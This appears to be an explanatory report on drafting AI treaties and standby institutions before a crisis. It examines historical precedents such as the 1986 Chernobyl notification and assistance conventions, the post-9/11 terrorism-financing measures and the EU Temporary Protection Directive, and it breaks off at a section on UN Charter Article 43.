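# Treaties and institutions prepared in advance for adoption after an AI crisis

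## What does it mean to prepare a treaty or an institution before a crisis?

Treaties take years to negotiate, and often years more to take effect. Governments can do part of that work before they are willing to accept the obligations. They can write the text, agree on the event that would trigger it, or hire the staff who would run it. Some researchers and diplomats propose doing this now for artificial intelligence.

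Preparing a treaty or an institution in advance is meant to solve a timing problem. The leading AI powers will not currently accept binding international limits on AI development. After a serious accident or attack they might, but perhaps only for some months, until attention moves elsewhere and the old objections return. This period is the crisis window. Governments that start drafting only when it opens may still be arguing over definitions when it closes. People can agree on the need to prepare early even if they disagree about what an AI treaty should contain.

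### Four things governments can prepare

The simplest form of preparation is off-the-shelf text, which is treaty language that someone drafts before a crisis and keeps until governments want it. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, give an example from the ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol. The United States led the drafting of an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases, years before enough governments would support one. When enough did, in 2016, the draft helped them reach the Kigali Amendment relatively quickly. Such a draft doesn't commit states to anything, and after a crisis they must still decide whether to rewrite it, adopt it and be bound by it. Kigali is a slightly odd example for a paper about crises, because no sudden disaster preceded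 it, but it is good evidence that a draft can stay usable for years, at least where there is a working treaty to attach it to.

A conditional treaty goes much further, because states join it now, though its main duties begin only when a defined condition holds. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 works roughly this way, since its members promised to assist one another if somebody attacks one of them. An AI version might oblige its members to halt the training of systems above a compute threshold (a set amount of computation) once government testers find a named dangerous capability. States would already have consented to this duty, but after the shock they would still have to establish that the condition has occurred, which may be a bitter argument, and then keep their word.

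A dormant mechanism is a power or procedure that is already law but has no effect until someone activates it. The European Union passed a directive on temporary protection for refugees in 2001, and its governments first activated it in March 2022, for people fleeing Ukraine. States have already consented to the power and the procedure for using it, but they still have to decide to use it. A dormant mechanism is hard to distinguish from a conditional treaty whose condition depends on a vote. The difference is clearer when the trigger, meaning whatever activates the duty or the power, is a measurement. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a trigger of this kind in banking, where regulators score large banks on their importance to the financial system, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements.

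The last of the four is a standby body, a secretariat or commission that has staff and money before the treaty it is meant to serve enters into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, yet its preparatory commission in Vienna runs a worldwide network of sensors. Member states have agreed to fund the commission and let it build this network, but several states whose ratification the treaty requires have not ratified it. They would still have to decide whether to do so after a crisis.

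Wilkinson and colleagues use "off-the-shelf" and "dormant" more or less interchangeably, but the two differ greatly in law. An off-the-shelf text is a draft that binds nobody, whereas a dormant power already has a legal basis.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Treaty-making starts with negotiation, which ends when the states involved adopt a text. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, which sets out the general rules, requires the consent of all the states that drew up the text for adoption. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Adoption makes the wording final but does not oblige any state to follow it.

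Signing a treaty usually does not bind a state to its terms. Where a treaty provides for ratification, a signature signals that the state is willing to continue the process, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Signing does create one obligation, to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, a formal international act that often follows a vote in its parliament. The treaty usually enters into force once a set number of states have ratified it.

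The table shows how much of this route lies behind each kind of preparation on the day of the shock.

| | Negotiation | Adoption | Signature and ratification | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf text | Partly or wholly done | To do | To do | To do |
| Conditional treaty | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Dormant mechanism in a treaty | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Standby body (for the treaty it serves) | Usually done | Usually done | Under way | To do |

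Drafting a treaty in advance shortens negotiation and can make adoption quick, since a conference that already has an agreed text needs only to vote. It does much less to speed up ratification, which each country does at its own pace. In a 2000 report quoted in the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), the UN Secretary-General said that many countries lacked the expertise and resources to take part fully in treaties, especially where they had to pass national legislation first. A draft treaty could come with a model national law to help with that legislation, though parliaments would still have to pass it.

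Political will can speed up even these steps. At the three-day Millennium Summit in September 2000, 84 countries carried out a combined 274 signatures, ratifications and similar acts on more than 40 existing treaties. Some treaties also allow definitive signature, which the glossary of DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, lists among the acts that express consent to be bound. A government with the domestic authority to sign on those terms does not need to ratify the treaty separately. States can also provisionally apply a treaty, or part of it, before it enters into force.

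Whether and when a treaty takes effect depends largely on its final clauses, the procedural articles at the end. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003) gives the example of the International Copper Study Group, whose founding terms could not definitively take effect until states with at least 80 per cent of the trade in copper had accepted them. Drafters of an AI treaty could set a similar threshold for computing capacity, but this would give the United States, which hosts most of the world's AI supercomputers, a veto over the treaty. Requiring only a few ratifications would let the treaty take effect sooner, but possibly without the states that matter most.

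A treaty's clauses on how to join and when it starts apply as soon as it is adopted, before the treaty is in force. So a text that states have adopted and left open for signature is much closer to taking effect than a draft on a think tank's website, even if neither binds anyone yet. A government that changed its mind after a disaster could sign the adopted text the same day, but with the draft it would first have to find other governments willing to convene a conference.

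### Why a crisis might make governments willing

The idea of a window comes from political science. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), described policymaking as three largely separate streams. In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem. In the second, specialists work out policies. The third is politics, which includes elections, changes of government and the public mood. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise the theory, a policy window occasionally opens, giving an often brief chance to join the three streams and get an issue onto the agenda.

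In Kingdon's account, a solution has to be available when the policy window opens, so a draft written beforehand has an advantage over one started afterwards. But even a good draft will go unused while the politics are wrong. A window also closes if no single alternative emerges, according to the summary of Kingdon in the Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*. Five rival AI treaties, each with its own backers, could therefore be worse than one mediocre text that everybody has read. Reaching the agenda doesn't guarantee adoption either. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, starts from the puzzle that governments take up some policies for discussion and then never adopt them.

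Kingdon mentioned crises as one thing that draws attention to a problem, and Thomas Birkland turned that remark into a research programme on "focusing events", which are sudden, relatively rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. Interest groups could then mobilise, some to expand the issue and others to contain it. These effects depended on the kind of event and on who made up the policy community around it.

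On this account, a prepared text is a tool for the groups that want to expand the issue. It gives them something definite to demand, though it also gives their opponents something definite to attack. Birkland's work offers little reason to expect governments to take up a text that no organised group is promoting. Birkland (2018) also says it is appealing to think that events reduce ambiguity and so hasten the adoption of policies that address the "real" problem, but that this idea needs careful consideration. For example, after an AI-assisted attack on a bank, the only treaty available might be one written with runaway systems in mind.

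Advocates of preparation like to quote a remark from the economist Milton Friedman's 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, reproduced in *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023). Friedman thought that governments in a crisis adopt whatever ideas are "lying around", and that people like him should keep alternatives in circulation until they became "politically inevitable". This is the most encouraging of the three predictions for anyone drafting a treaty, since it implies that what governments do depends on which ideas are ready. It is also the least tested, being a remark in a preface, and it applies to bad ideas as well as good ones. The same page refers to Naomi Klein's *The Shock Doctrine* (2007), which describes the pattern as a danger because whoever has a programme ready can push it through while the public is too shaken to object.

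Kingdon and Birkland both wrote mainly about American domestic policy, where one legislature has to act. A treaty needs policy windows to open in several countries at roughly the same time. An AI disaster might alarm the US government but not China's, and neither theory is much help in estimating how often windows would open in both countries together.

### The case for expecting deadlock until then

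Wilkinson and colleagues apply this thinking to AI. In March 2026, they judged that binding coordination on the most advanced systems was close to impossible and that better-designed summits would not change that. The United States can regulate its AI companies at home, so it has no incentive to constrain them by treaty. China cannot accept verification that would give outsiders access to its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) or training processes. Both think getting ahead could bring a strategic advantage. Many other countries depend on one of them for technology and worry more about losing access than about weak rules.

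According to the paper, the institutions that might break the deadlock are weak. The UN tends to negotiate by consensus, which pulls its texts towards whatever the least willing state will accept, and it lacks technical capacity and speed. Public funding is also small compared with private spending. The paper compares an industry estimate of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 with the €1 billion that the EU allocated to implement and enforce its AI Act. Governments also disagree about what AI systems can do, and companies hold most of the evidence that could settle the disagreement.

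The paper argues that a crisis makes doing nothing worse than cooperating, shortens the time for decisions and weakens those who can normally block them. It does not present this as desirable, and calls preparing for a crisis "explicitly second-best". It also argues that crises have historically sped up the use of existing pathways, such as legal mandates, international forums and emergency procedures, and have rarely created new ones. In the financial crisis of 2008, central banks, finance ministries and the G20 handled most of the response, and the new Financial Stability Board succeeded an older forum. When the Chernobyl disaster led to binding conventions on nuclear accidents in 1986, states already had the International Atomic Energy Agency to negotiate in. The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in a day in May 2017, and Britain reorganised its handling of cyber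 emergencies as a result. The attack led to very little internationally, which the paper attributes to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism.

COVID-19 fits the claim less well. The World Health Organization already had a legal procedure for declaring an international emergency, which it used in January 2020, but governments then mostly acted separately. The paper attributes this to the organisation's lack of enforcement powers and earlier decline, and to governments' lack of shared trust and an agreed account of the facts. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that an existing pathway is at best one condition among several. Three case studies, chosen to show different styles of response, cannot establish how much the pathway matters.

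The claim about pathways is also hard to reconcile with the paper's first recommendation, to draft off-the-shelf treaties, because an unadopted draft is not a pathway. If crises mostly activate what already exists, the evidence favours dormant mechanisms and standby bodies over text alone, or at least favours text that attaches to a working institution, as the Kigali draft did. The paper partly concedes this when it suggests that existing organisations write their own crisis protocols. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI without waiting for states to agree on a treaty.

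Either a central body or a network could be in charge. A central body would be one international organisation with its own authority over AI. In a network, national bodies, such as the AI safety institutes that test advanced systems for their governments, would keep their authority and cooperate. Wilkinson and colleagues think a formal organisation for crisis response may become feasible later. For now, they would start from the existing network of institutes, with rapid-response teams among countries that already share intelligence.

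## Why could the 1986 nuclear accident conventions be agreed in five months?

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried radioactive fallout across Europe. Exactly five months later, governments meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna adopted two treaties. The Early Notification Convention requires a state to warn others when an accident at one of its facilities may send radioactive material across a border. The Assistance Convention sets the terms on which states help one another after an accident.

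Wilkinson and colleagues cite this case to support their claim that crises speed up existing pathways. It is also relevant to their proposal for off-the-shelf treaties, because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subjects of both conventions shortly before the accident. Negotiators therefore had both a prepared text and a working institution, and only a comparison with slower cases could show how much each contributed to the speed of agreement.

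### From the explosion to entry into force

| Date | Days after the accident | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April 1986 | 0 | The reactor explodes |
| 21 May | 25 | The IAEA's Board of Governors asks for two draft agreements |
| 21 July | 86 | Government experts begin work in Vienna |
| 8 August or mid-August | 104 to about 111 | The experts finish |
| 26 September | 153 | The agency's General Conference adopts both conventions |
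| 27 October | 184 | The Early Notification Convention enters into force |
| 26 February 1987 | 306 | The Assistance Convention enters into force |

Only the date when the drafting ended is uncertain. *Intercambio de información y ayuda mutua en casos de emergencia* (Collins, Emmerson and Ha-Vinh, in the agency's bulletin for autumn 1986) reports that the experts met from 21 July to 8 August. *Multilateral conventions* (Watanabe, 1987) reports that experts from 62 countries produced the drafts within five weeks, by mid-August.

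The experts needed at most five of the 22 weeks between the explosion and adoption. Two months passed between the Board's decision and the first day of the meeting, and roughly another six weeks between the finished drafts and the conference. Some of those two months probably went on drafting too, since the IAEA's published record of the negotiations contains a working draft of each agreement. But much of the time went on moving the texts through an organisation of 113 members, and a perfect draft on the day of the accident would not have removed that delay.

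The Board, the agency's executive body, sent the drafts to a special session of the General Conference with a short report, the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), the 94 delegations present adopted both texts by consensus after three days of discussion. Fifty countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed at once.

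The notification treaty needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and it took effect a month after adoption. The Assistance Convention took four months longer. A newspaper reported at the time that many states would have to pass legislation before they could join. Most countries with working nuclear plants said they would observe the notification rules in the meantime.

### Two decades of earlier drafts

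The idea of an accident treaty was more than twenty years old by 1986. In 1963 Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden signed an emergency assistance agreement with the IAEA, and a year later the agency's members asked its Board to encourage similar agreements. Experts wrote a draft in 1965, and a committee of the Board revised it in 1966. According to Collins and colleagues, the agency circulated model bilateral and multilateral agreements in June 1967, but only as guidance. Governments had concluded that a multilateral agreement on emergency assistance was unattainable, according to three IAEA lawyers in *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), a volume the agency produced with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA).

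Interest revived after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States submitted a resolution under which the agency would convene government representatives to prepare a convention on nuclear safety cooperation and emergency help. The lawyers write that governments had always recognised the benefits of a binding agreement but expected the negotiation to take time. They therefore chose to develop advisory guidelines first, which they might use later to negotiate a treaty. This is unusually good evidence that the guidelines were non-binding because governments had postponed the treaty, and that at least some governments had its later negotiation in mind.

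In a resolution adopted in February 1982, the Board asked only that experts study the most appropriate means of mutual assistance. An expert group met that summer, and the Board approved its recommendations in September. A second group, with experts and observers from 22 member states, settled the assistance guidelines in five days in April 1983. A third, from 19 member states including the Soviet Union and the United States, dealt with notification in May 1984. The agency published the second group's results in January 1984 and the third's in January 1985, as information circulars INFCIRC/310 and INFCIRC/321.

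According to the introduction to the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (1984), states could use the provisions as a model for bilateral or regional agreements. A state in trouble and a state offering help could also agree to them during the emergency itself. In that second use, the provisions were off-the-shelf text in the strict sense, though for two states at a time.

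Few governments seem to have wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance. Collins and colleagues, all agency officials, wrote that countries which could have benefited were reluctant to make formal arrangements. Governments usually thought, by their account, that guidance was nice to have and would be there if anyone needed it, which probably nobody would, so it ended up on dusty shelves in libraries and storerooms. They recommended turning the most important guidance into legal instruments. Agency officials could be expected to recommend this, but the Soviet Union's behaviour in April 1986 supports them. Its experts had helped to prepare the notification guidelines, yet it took 68 hours to disclose the explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, said "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation" when reporters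 asked him what the convention would have changed.

### How the guidelines became articles

On 21 May, the Board instructed the experts to take both sets of guidelines into account, and both clearly influenced the final treaty. The table compares four provisions of the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) with the matching articles in the Centre for International Law's copy of the treaty, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

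| Subject | Guidelines (January 1985) | Convention (September 1986) |
|---|---|---|
| Which events to report | A potential or actual release that might cross or has crossed a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" (para. 3.1) | An actual or likely release that has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State" (Art. 1) |
| Whom to call | States should tell each other their responsible authorities and contact points, which should be available 24 hours a day (para. 4.2) | States shall tell each other and the IAEA; their contact points and one inside the IAEA shall be available continuously (Art. 7) |
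| What to report | The facility; the nature, time and possible development of the accident; the release; weather and water conditions; protective measures; monitoring results (para. 4.3.2) | The same items, plus the assumed or established cause, more detail on the release, and its predicted behaviour over time (Art. 5) |
| Confidentiality | Recipients should preserve the confidentiality of any information (para. 4.3.4) | Recipients may use information without restriction unless the sender gave it in confidence (Art. 5) |

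The most obvious change from the guideline to the convention was that "should" became "shall". The convention also copied the phrase about radiological safety significance word for word, though neither document defines it. This hardly mattered in a guideline that states could adapt as they liked, but in the convention the phrase became part of the condition for a legal duty. The Los Angeles Times reported that, shortly before adoption, a number of governments feared that loopholes in the wording could be used to justify delay and secrecy. Reusing non-binding text in a treaty can bring in vagueness that negotiators don't have time to remove.

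Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, gave a different reason to doubt that the duty would work. He maintained that his government had been slow in April because it had not understood the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would leave the country. A government that made the same mistake today would also be late, though it would now be breaching a treaty.

The experts left out a practical test in the guidelines that might have made the vague phrase more specific. Under that test, a neighbouring state should be told immediately if the plant's emergency plan called for alerting authorities outside the site and the emergency planning area extended across the border. The test works for a plant near a border, but it would not have helped Belgium, which told the IAEA's special session that the radioactive cloud had come from an accident 2,000 km away.

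The convention goes furthest beyond its source guidelines in the range of states to which the duty is owed. The guidelines were written with neighbouring states in mind, whereas the convention's duty extends to any state that a release may physically affect. The Austrian lawyer Berthold Moser, in a 1989 article that the NEA and IAEA reprinted, stresses the same contrast with the bilateral agreements that European neighbours had already signed. The new default on confidentiality also moved towards openness, though a state can still insist that the information it shares be kept secret.

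The convention, however, left out the guidelines' entire chapter on joint planning. States following that chapter would have tested their emergency plans in joint exercises, harmonised their protective measures and prepared to receive people evacuated across the border. Under the convention, they may consider further arrangements among themselves if they think it appropriate.

The assistance guidelines similarly influenced the Assistance Convention, whose preamble notes the IAEA's work on them (IAEA, 2019). Under the guidelines, a state that asks for help should reimburse the helpers' costs unless the two agree otherwise, give their staff the necessary immunities and exempt their equipment from taxes and duties. According to the Los Angeles Times's summary, the convention obliges the state receiving help to pay promptly for anything not donated and to return borrowed equipment where possible,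 and it gives helpers immunity from arrest, legal proceedings and taxation. Such terms are tedious to work out, and a country with a burning reactor is in a poor position to negotiate them, so it helps to draft them early.

### The dispute over weapons, and what the conventions left out

The main argument was over the scope of the notification convention, the subject of the only separate set of proposals listed in the IAEA's record of the negotiations. *Chernobyl's Legacy*, a Los Angeles Times editorial written during the talks, reported a consensus that states should also give notice of accidents in military production reactors and in the reactors of warships and submarines. The final text does cover these, since Article 1 applies to "any nuclear reactor wherever located", and Moser reads it as covering both civil and military uses.

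The list in Article 1 does not include nuclear weapons or weapons tests. Under Article 3, states "may notify" others of accidents outside the list, but this adds almost nothing in law, because a state hardly needs a treaty's permission to warn its neighbours. The gap was easier to accept because the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China pledged, outside the treaty, to disclose a weapons accident that appeared likely to affect a neighbouring country.

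France had accepted a similar compromise in agreements with Switzerland in 1979 and West Germany in 1981. It promised to report any event that might have radiological effects across the border, except for information that was secret for military reasons. India complained about the military omission when it signed the 1986 convention. Moser called the omission regrettable but thought it explicable, because nuclear-armed states would not submit their military sector to international rules.

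Other delegations wanted a lower threshold. The Netherlands called on states to report voluntarily any accident that required an emergency response outside the plant, without waiting until contamination seemed likely to cross a border. The conference referred this and all similar proposals to the Board for later discussion. It met the September deadline this way, but gave up changes when their supporters had the most leverage.

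States also postponed the question of liability. West European governments said that Chernobyl had cost them hundreds of millions of dollars, mainly in contaminated food. The Soviet Union, which belonged to neither of the two liability conventions then in force, refused to consider compensation. It argued that the food restrictions had been unnecessary and that no international mechanism existed for determining liability. Watanabe reports that in March 1987 the agency's committee on liability decided to work first on a protocol linking the two conventions and to treat state liability as a longer-term possibility. The protocol followed in 1988. According to the IAEA, a revision of one of the old conventions and a new convention on supplementary compensation came only in 1997.

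The other large omission was binding safety standards. Governments had agreed on how to warn each other about a dangerous reactor, but had accepted no new obligation to make reactors safer. Blix said after the adoption that the agency would consider mandatory minimum standards.

### Which explanation holds up best?

The guidelines clearly saved the experts work, but they don't explain why governments wanted a treaty in 1986. The agency had circulated model agreements in 1967, but no treaty had followed, and after Three Mile Island it took almost five years to publish the first set of guidelines. Another IAEA treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, shows how slowly a prepared text can lead to a binding treaty without a disaster. As Watanabe describes, the agency issued recommendations on guarding such material in 1972. Governments adopted a convention based on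 the same concern in 1979, but it entered into force only in February 1987, the same month as the Assistance Convention.

The agency's existence is a weak explanation for the same reason, since it already existed in 1967 and 1982 with much the same structure. But once governments wanted a treaty, the agency allowed them to start almost immediately. Its Board could meet within a month of the accident, its staff could host the experts, and its General Conference could adopt the result. Nobody had to decide who would issue the invitations or which states could take part.

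The shock of Chernobyl changed what governments wanted. Three Mile Island had also been a shock, but it had not contaminated food in other countries. The IAEA lawyers write that governments now stopped regarding the safety of nuclear plants as a strictly national concern. Governments also had an industry to protect. About 390 nuclear plants were operating, and one delegate told the IAEA's special session that the accident had been nearly fatal to nuclear energy and that the industry's future was at stake. Several governments argued that the agreements would help to restore public confidence. The states with reactors, whose consent mattered most, therefore had a commercial reason to agree to something quickly. Other disasters may not have this effect, because it depends on the owners of the technology believing that a treaty would help to save it.

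Soviet willingness mattered because a warning system would have been of little use to West Europeans without the country that had just failed to warn them. An IAEA document dated 20 May, the day before the Board's decision, carried Mikhail Gorbachev's call for an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy. In Vienna, Soviet specialists later gave a detailed account of the accident, a change from the Soviet government's silence in April. But while the government accepted duties about future accidents, it refused to pay for the one that had happened, which suggests that its cooperation depended heavily on how little the conventions demanded.

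The conventions demanded very little of states. The notification convention requires a state to report an accident that other countries would probably detect anyway, as their monitors did in April 1986, but not to change how it builds or runs reactors. According to the summary in the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, each state decides whether it can give the help requested, and on what terms. States can also opt out of arbitration and the International Court of Justice when they join the notification convention.

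The strongest evidence that this modesty mattered is the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which involved the same disaster and the same agency but took more than eight years. Suggestions for a treaty on the safety of nuclear power went back to the 1960s, and Gorbachev had asked for an international regime. At the time of Chernobyl, the agency had five codes of practice and 55 safety guides for nuclear plants, far more prepared text than it had on notification. Yet it took until September 1991 for an IAEA conference to recognise the value of moving towards a framework convention, meaning a treaty with general duties to which states can add detail later. Governments adopted the convention on 17 June 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996, ten and a half years after the accident.

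Even then it was a cautious treaty. After long deliberations, negotiators limited it to civil nuclear power plants on land, despite support for covering the whole nuclear fuel cycle. Its members must have laws and a regulator, submit national reports every three years and attend meetings where other members review them. The preamble, in the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety* (2019), reaffirms that each state is responsible for safety and calls the treaty an "incentive Convention", its drafters' term for a treaty whose members are supposed to improve because their peers read their reports. The IAEA lawyers, who are not neutral, think the reviews proved early pessimists wrong. By 2005 every state with an operating nuclear power plant had joined.

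This comparison can't easily separate the effect of the duties' content from the effect of timing, because governments signed the easy agreements while public attention was high and took up the hard one later. By 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing, and Chernobyl was presumably putting less pressure on governments to agree. On this evidence alone, a draft safety convention, as distinct from codes and guides, might have passed in September 1986, but the Fukushima disaster makes that look less likely.

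When a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011, governments already had treaties on notification, assistance and safety, and the IAEA had 25 more years of experience than in 1986. They relied on these treaties and the agency in their response. The IAEA's members endorsed an action plan that September, and the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety held an extraordinary meeting on how the accident should affect their reviews. The agency's legal director described the meeting in a bulletin from the NEA (2013). The IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety* lists stronger peer review and better practical arrangements for emergencies among the results.

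Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required states to design new plants to prevent large radioactive releases, and to upgrade existing plants towards the same goal. A diplomatic conference considered the proposal in Vienna in February 2015, almost four years after the Fukushima accident, but could not reach consensus. It instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, a set of non-binding principles with much the same aim. So a disaster, a working agency and a drafted amendment were not enough to change the law on how states build reactors. Existing treaties may also have made a new obligation seem less urgent.

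These cases suggest that the shock and the modest duties made agreement possible in 1986, while the agency and the guidelines made it fast. Without the guidelines, the experts might have needed months and missed the September conference. They would probably still have produced a notification treaty eventually, because the duty is simple and almost every government wanted it, though nobody can test that. For AI, this makes 1986 a much better precedent for a treaty on reporting serious incidents than for one that limits the training of powerful systems. Like reactor standards, a limit on training would interfere with what states and companies do at home, and having a draft ready would not remove that objection.

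### New tasks for an existing agency

In 1986 governments already had a central body, the IAEA, which was nearly thirty years old and had had a plan for arranging emergency assistance since 1959. The conventions added to its duties. It must pass on notifications, keep an up-to-date list of contact points and, on request, coordinate help between states. It must also, if asked, look into radiation monitoring for a country that has no nuclear activities but borders on one that has them and is outside the notification treaty.

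None of this gave the IAEA authority over any country's reactors. Blix announced that the agency's safety budget would rise from $6 million to $8 million a year and that it would carry out about 12 inspections of operating procedures in 1987 instead of three, but the inspections were voluntary. National authorities kept their powers and the IAEA acted as a clearing house between them, so in practice the arrangement was closer to a network than to a central regulator.

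The treaties were adopted quickly, but many of the practical arrangements for carrying them out came later. The agency first published its manual for notification and assistance in January 1989, and its manual for a worldwide network of national response teams dates from 2000. It now has a 24-hour emergency centre and runs international exercises, including one in May 2005 that simulated a serious emergency at a Romanian plant.

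Despite its modest beginning, the notification treaty has 136 parties, four of them international organisations, according to the NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Within a year of adoption, the UN Environment Programme had proposed conventions on chemical accidents modelled on the 1986 texts.

The experts who met in July 1986 did not have to decide where a secretariat would sit, how members would vote or who would pay for it, because the IAEA's founders had settled these questions in the 1950s. Governments founding a new AI authority during a crisis would have to negotiate them as well as the treaty, unless they had done so beforehand or could give the work to an existing organisation.

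## Which other prepared instruments were used when a crisis came, and which were not?

The nuclear accident conventions of 1986 are a single case, and one that favours the argument for preparation. Since 1945 governments have prepared for other emergencies with treaties, troops, oil reserves and asylum rules. When the emergencies came, they used some of these and not others. They left one European law unused in 2015, then activated it within days in 2022.

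### Two terrorism treaties on 11 September 2001

The UN General Assembly adopted the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism on 9 December 1999. States that join it must make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorist attacks, and must be able to freeze such money. The convention needed 22 ratifications to enter into force. By 11 September 2001 it had four, from Botswana, Sri Lanka, the United Kingdom and Uzbekistan.

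Seventeen days after the attacks, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which imposed some of the same duties on every UN member. Palmason, in *United Nations takes steps to eliminate international terrorism*, an article from the International Monetary Fund's UN office, puts the number of states bound at 189. Almost none of them had accepted the earlier text that contained these duties, but they didn't have to ratify the resolution, because UN members promise in the 1945 Charter to carry out the Council's decisions.

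A table in an IMF handbook for drafters of national laws shows which parts of the convention Resolution 1373 covers. It lists the resolution next to the articles on criminalising terrorist finance and freezing assets, but not next to those on corporate liability, jurisdiction, or refusing political and philosophical excuses. The Security Council also copied the convention's description of the crime almost word for word but left out its definition of a terrorist attack, which the drafters had taken largely from nine earlier treaties. Governments therefore had to act against terrorist financing, but each decided for itself who counted as a terrorist.

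The treaty also benefited from the attacks. It took effect on 10 April 2002, 211 days after them. Of the 26 states that had joined by then, 22 did so after 11 September, according to UN News' *UN treaty to curb financing for terrorism comes into force*. It now has 191 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism*. The Council's shortcut was about twelve times faster than ratification, but it covered less, and it worked only because none of the five permanent members objected. The United States and China are both permanent members, so an AI treaty could take the same route only with the consent of both.

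That September, a UN committee was already negotiating a draft of another terrorism treaty, a comprehensive convention that India had proposed in 1996. Palmason reports that the Secretary-General urged states both to ratify the existing treaties and to agree on this one. More than twenty years later they still had not agreed, because they could not settle whether the treaty should cover armed struggle against foreign occupation, or the acts of a state's own armed forces.

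This is about as close to a controlled comparison as treaty history offers, because the shock, the organisation and the subject were the same for both texts. States had finished arguing over only one of the two texts before the attacks. The attacks made governments much more willing to act against terrorists but did little to resolve their disagreement over who counts as a terrorist.

### The same directive in 2015 and 2022

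The EU adopted its Temporary Protection Directive in July 2001, after the wars in Bosnia and Kosovo had driven hundreds of thousands of people into its member states. The directive allows governments to give a whole group of people the right to stay, work and use public services without first examining each person's asylum claim. The European Commission must propose activating it, and a qualified majority of governments must then agree that there is a "mass influx" of displaced people, a term for which the directive sets no numerical threshold.

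Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The European Commission made its proposal on 2 March, by which time more than 650,000 people had crossed into the EU. EU governments approved the proposal unanimously on 4 March, eight days after the invasion.

In 2015 more than a million people reached Europe by sea, about half of them from Syria. The Commission did not propose activating the EU's Temporary Protection Directive, and the governments never voted on it. The EU first activated the directive in 2022, for people fleeing Ukraine. The law was the same in both years, so its wording and legal status can't explain why the EU used it only in 2022.

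One explanation is that governments in 2015 had to decide how many people each country would take, and the directive provides no binding formula for this. Most of the arrivals landed in Greece and Italy and wanted to go on to Germany or Sweden. Under the directive, governments announce how many people they can receive, and a transfer needs the agreement of both the person and the receiving country. Some governments also feared that granting protection to a whole group would encourage more people to come. Governments instead improvised a scheme in September 2015, voting to relocate 160,000 asylum seekers from Greece and Italy despite opposition from the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. They eventually moved about 35,000.

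In 2022 the question of how to divide refugees among countries hardly came up, because Ukrainians could already enter the EU without a visa for 90 days and governments let them choose where to live. Poland and Hungary, which had refused to take part in the earlier relocations, now had the refugees at their own borders and had good reason to want them free to move on. Most EU governments also saw Russia's attack as a threat to themselves. Many critics point to prejudice as well, since the people who came in 2015 were mostly Muslims from outside Europe. It is hard to say how much each of these factors mattered, but none of them concerns how well the directive was drafted.

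In September 2020 the Commission proposed repealing the directive, partly because nobody had activated it in nineteen years. It was still in force when the invasion began because the EU had been slow to agree on the replacement.

### A forum that became a board

The G7 countries created the Financial Stability Forum in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, so that finance ministries, central banks and regulators could share their concerns. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008. Two months later the leaders of the G20 told the forum to admit more emerging economies, and on 2 April 2009, 199 days after the collapse, they turned it into the Financial Stability Board, with more members and a broader mandate. This was about twenty months after credit markets first seized up in August 2007.

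This is a weak case of preparation, because nobody had drafted a charter for the new board before the crisis. The G20 did have a small secretariat in Basel, officials who already knew each other, and 67 recommendations that the forum had published in April 2008. The leaders could also upgrade the forum quickly, without any parliament's approval, because the board rests on no treaty and its decisions do not legally bind its members.

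Wilkinson and colleagues point out a drawback of that speed. Poorer countries harmed by the crisis had little say in the rules that followed, because advanced economies dominated the institutions where much of the rule-making happened. A body that exists before a crisis responds to it with the members it already has.

### Soldiers on paper and soldiers on call

States that ratified the UN Charter promised under Article 43 to make armed forces available to the Security Council. They left the numbers, the types of force and the bases to "special agreements", which they were to negotiate as soon as possible and ratify separately.

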